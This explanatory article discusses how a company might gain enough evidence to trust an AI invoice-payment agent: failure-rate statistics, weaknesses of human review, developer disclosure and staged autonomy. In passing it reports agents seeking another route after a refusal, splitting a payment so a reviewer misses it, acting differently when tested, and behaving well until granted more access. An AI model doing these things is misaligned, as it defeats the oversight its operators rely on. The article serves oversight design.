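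Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. They think coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable where nobody checks the result.

### How many clean runs it takes

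Suppose the invoice agent has paid n invoices without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the invoices are independent and representative of future ones, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). Taking logarithms gives pn ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

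| Failure rate to rule out | Clean invoices needed | Time at 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25 years |

Showing that an agent fails on no more than one invoice in 10,000 takes a test of about 30,000 invoices if it makes no failures, and about 47,000 if it makes one. The agent has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails on one invoice in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, compared with 74 percent for an agent that fails on one in 100,000.

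An invoice counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the company's checks catch 60 percent of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n, and the 30 months increase to 50.

By this method, it would take about three billion clean flight hours to demonstrate the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Regulators can't wait that long, so they also demand evidence about the design, such as evidence that the software always responds in the same way. There is little evidence of this kind for a language model, but there can be for the code around it. For example, a programmer can read and test a gateway that refuses any account missing from the supplier file, without waiting for 30 months of payments.

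Limits in code also reduce how much evidence a company needs before trusting an agent. If no payment can exceed €10,000, a failure rate of one in 1,000 costs at most €10 per payment on average. Some companies could accept that risk after three months without a failure. Without the limit, even one failure in 10,000 might be too many.

### When past runs stop counting

The 3/n rule assumes that past and future invoices come from the same source and are handled by the same agent. A model update breaks that assumption. If the provider replaces the model every three months, the company never collects more than about 3,000 invoices on one version, so it can't use this method to show that the failure rate is much below one in 1,000. *Toward Continuous Assurance* describes unannounced changes to tools, data sources and permissions, which can undermine past evidence in the same way.

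The company can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on archived invoices in a test copy of its systems. It has a record of how it handled those invoices, and it could process 30,000 of them much faster than they originally arrived. This is probably the best answer to the objection that the rule makes autonomy impractical. But the archive contains only past layouts and frauds, some of the recorded decisions may be wrong, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

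Thirty clean months of ordinary invoices provide almost no evidence about how the agent handles attacks. A fraudster could send honest invoices until the company stops reviewing his payments. The evidence has to come from people who try to break the agent, and the company still needs limits that hold when an attack succeeds.

### Human review as a substitute

If the company lacks this evidence, it can have a clerk approve every payment before it goes to the bank, but the clerk can only stop the agent's mistakes that they notice.

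Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention (approval fatigue). They also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias). And they are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own, so a clerk who reads "Account matches, pay €4,200?" before opening the invoice is more likely to approve the payment.

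Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when something goes wrong. A clerk who hasn't processed an invoice for a year may no longer recognise an odd one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses before important decisions, rotating reviewers and training them to notice fatigue. Their position paper draws heavily on older automation and on writing and chat tools, so it doesn't establish how quickly a clerk's attention fades when checking payments.

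*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the request may not contain the information the reviewer needs. If the agent splits a €14,000 invoice into two payments, a clerk who sees only one of them has no reason to object.

Developers of coding agents face the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Because the study collected only cases of damage, it can't show how often approval requests prevented it.

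Products offer few good alternatives to repeatedly asking the user for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a trade-off between fatigue and security. Permanent approval saves effort but gradually widens what the agent may do unchecked. Software that asks only about risky actions might avoid the trade-off, but the paper found no commercial product that worked this way. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to asking the user is often a language model that approves actions, and the user may have little control over it.

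Refusing an agent's request may not prevent the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if the user objected to the action itself.

### What happened at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how review changes as workload grows. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

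The company reached its target after ten months. By then the number of changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load had about doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while about half of all changes were still approved without comment. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

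The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading. But a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may need no comment.

Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and bug fixes didn't become unusually common after AI-written changes. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught enough, or the lost human comments had rarely pointed out serious defects. But insecure or hard-to-maintain code can stay in place for years, and the study had no data on such problems. The company also gave its engineers AI tools without spending limits, so results may differ elsewhere.

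These results weaken any general claim that less human review means worse work. They don't show that the invoice company could cut its reviews as safely. Programmers can reverse a bad change after merging it, but the company often can't recover a mistaken payment.

### When a review pays for itself

If 0.1 percent of the agent's payments are wrong and each wrong payment costs the company €5,000, the expected loss is €5 per payment. Having a clerk review each payment at a cost of €2 saves money only if the clerk catches more than 40 percent of the errors.

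At €30 an hour, €2 buys four minutes of the clerk's time. The clerk would see about one wrong payment a month among 1,000, and attention fades in work like that. The table compares three arrangements, using invented catch rates.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Saved per month | Cost per month | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alert clerk reviews all 1,000 payments | 60% | €3,000 | €2,000 | €1,000 gain |
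| A tired clerk reviews all 1,000 | 30% | €1,500 | €2,000 | €500 loss |
| Code selects 100 payments that contain 70% of the errors, and an alert clerk reviews those | 42% | €2,100 | €200 | €1,900 gain |

Selecting payments for a clerk to review works well only if the errors are concentrated in the payments selected. The agent's confidence is a doubtful guide to which ones to select, but code can pick out new suppliers, unusual amounts and recently changed bank details. The clerk should also review a few payments at random to find errors that the selection misses.

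The company can measure the catch rate by adding known errors to the clerk's queue and stopping them before they reach the bank. If the clerk caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate would probably lie between 45 and 74 percent, which is enough to justify the cost. The planted errors would also give the clerk something to find. If they don't resemble the agent's real mistakes, the measured rate will be too high.

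If the agent's error rate fell to 0.01 percent, the expected loss would be 50 cents, and even a perfect €2 review would cost more than it saved. A good enough agent can therefore make routine review pointless. But after three months without an error, the company still can't rule out an error rate of 0.1 percent, and at that rate it is worth paying an alert clerk to review the agent's work.

### What developers disclose

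Agent developers often do not publish the evidence that a company is missing. Staufer and colleagues compiled an index of 30 agents from public information up to the end of 2025, looking for eight items about safety and evaluation for each agent. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. They reported capability benchmark scores for nine, often without comparable information about safety. Only four agents had a system card, a document describing tests and risks, for the agent itself instead of just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

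The least information was available for the business platforms on which a company might build an invoice agent, where 66 percent of the safety entries were empty. HubSpot, for example, said that a security firm had tested its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform provider can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model, so neither has complete information.

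A developer with an empty entry may still have run tests, and large customers may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. Some developers will also have published more since the index closed.

The index also rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Business platforms often operate at levels 1 or 2 while someone designs the agent, then at levels 3 to 5 once it is running, when an incoming email may trigger it with nobody involved. The researchers found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that act autonomously. Some business platforms let customers stop all agents at once but not individual ones.

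### Granting autonomy in stages

Since developers publish so little, a company has to collect much of the evidence itself while limiting what the agent can do. Recent guidance recommends granting autonomy step by step. The broadest is a companion report on agentic risk from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It draws on developers' documents, academic research and government frameworks, and sets out ten principles for three phases of an agent's life.

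| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege; traceable identity; auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment (tests suited to the agent's autonomy and setting); resilience to attack; stability when agents interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance (checks that the agent still behaves as it did when approved); interruptibility; legibility (people can understand its decisions); human oversight |

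Under the human oversight principle, an agent needs frequent approvals at first, and the organisation requires fewer as the agent proves reliable. Approvals depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, so an agent might be allowed to read files freely long before it is allowed to delete them. Whoever deploys the agent decides how much autonomy to grant and what would expand or restrict it. Amazon Web Services has a similar scheme that automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event.

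The companion report describes its findings as exploratory. It finds wide agreement on least privilege but much less on managing groups of agents, and says that governance lags behind how organisations grant autonomy in practice. It also excludes agents that work as engineered but effectively pursue misaligned goals. Staged autonomy is least dependable against such agents because they might behave well until they have more access.

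Under Singapore's governance framework for agents, organisations should define points at which a person must approve an action, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-set limits. The invoice agent's payments are all hard to reverse, so on a strict reading a clerk would have to approve all 1,000. To avoid this, the company would have to set its own approval threshold or make payments easier to cancel.

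The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026. Its related work covers how to identify and authorise agents, how to test whether attackers can hijack them and how to grade trust in an agent's use of tools. NIST's earlier, general framework for AI risk calls for minimum performance and risk thresholds in a formal decision on whether to deploy a system.

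The invoice company could combine these ideas with the 3/n rule. At first, the agent would draft every payment and a clerk would decide each one independently, so that the evidence covered large invoices as well as small ones.

| Stage | What the agent may pay alone | Clean invoices required | Highest plausible average loss per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Nothing | None | None from unreviewed payments |
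| Small payments | Up to €1,000, to accounts on file | 300 | 1% × €1,000 = €10 |
| Routine payments | Up to €10,000, to accounts on file | 3,000 | 0.1% × €10,000 = €10 |

A clerk would handle new suppliers and changed bank details at every stage, because results on clean, routine invoices don't show how the agent would handle these cases. The table also doesn't include losses from a successful attack, so the company would need a daily limit on total payments. After a model update, the agent would return to drafting until the new version had passed a test on archived invoices. *Toward Continuous Assurance* similarly suggests restricting an agent that fails a readiness check until someone has fixed the problem.

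The company shouldn't treat the clerk's approvals as proof that the invoices were clean. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, so a clerk who approved 3,000 invoices in a row may simply have stopped checking them. The company should count a payment as clean only once it matches the purchase order, the delivery record and the bank statement, and the supplier has had time to complain.
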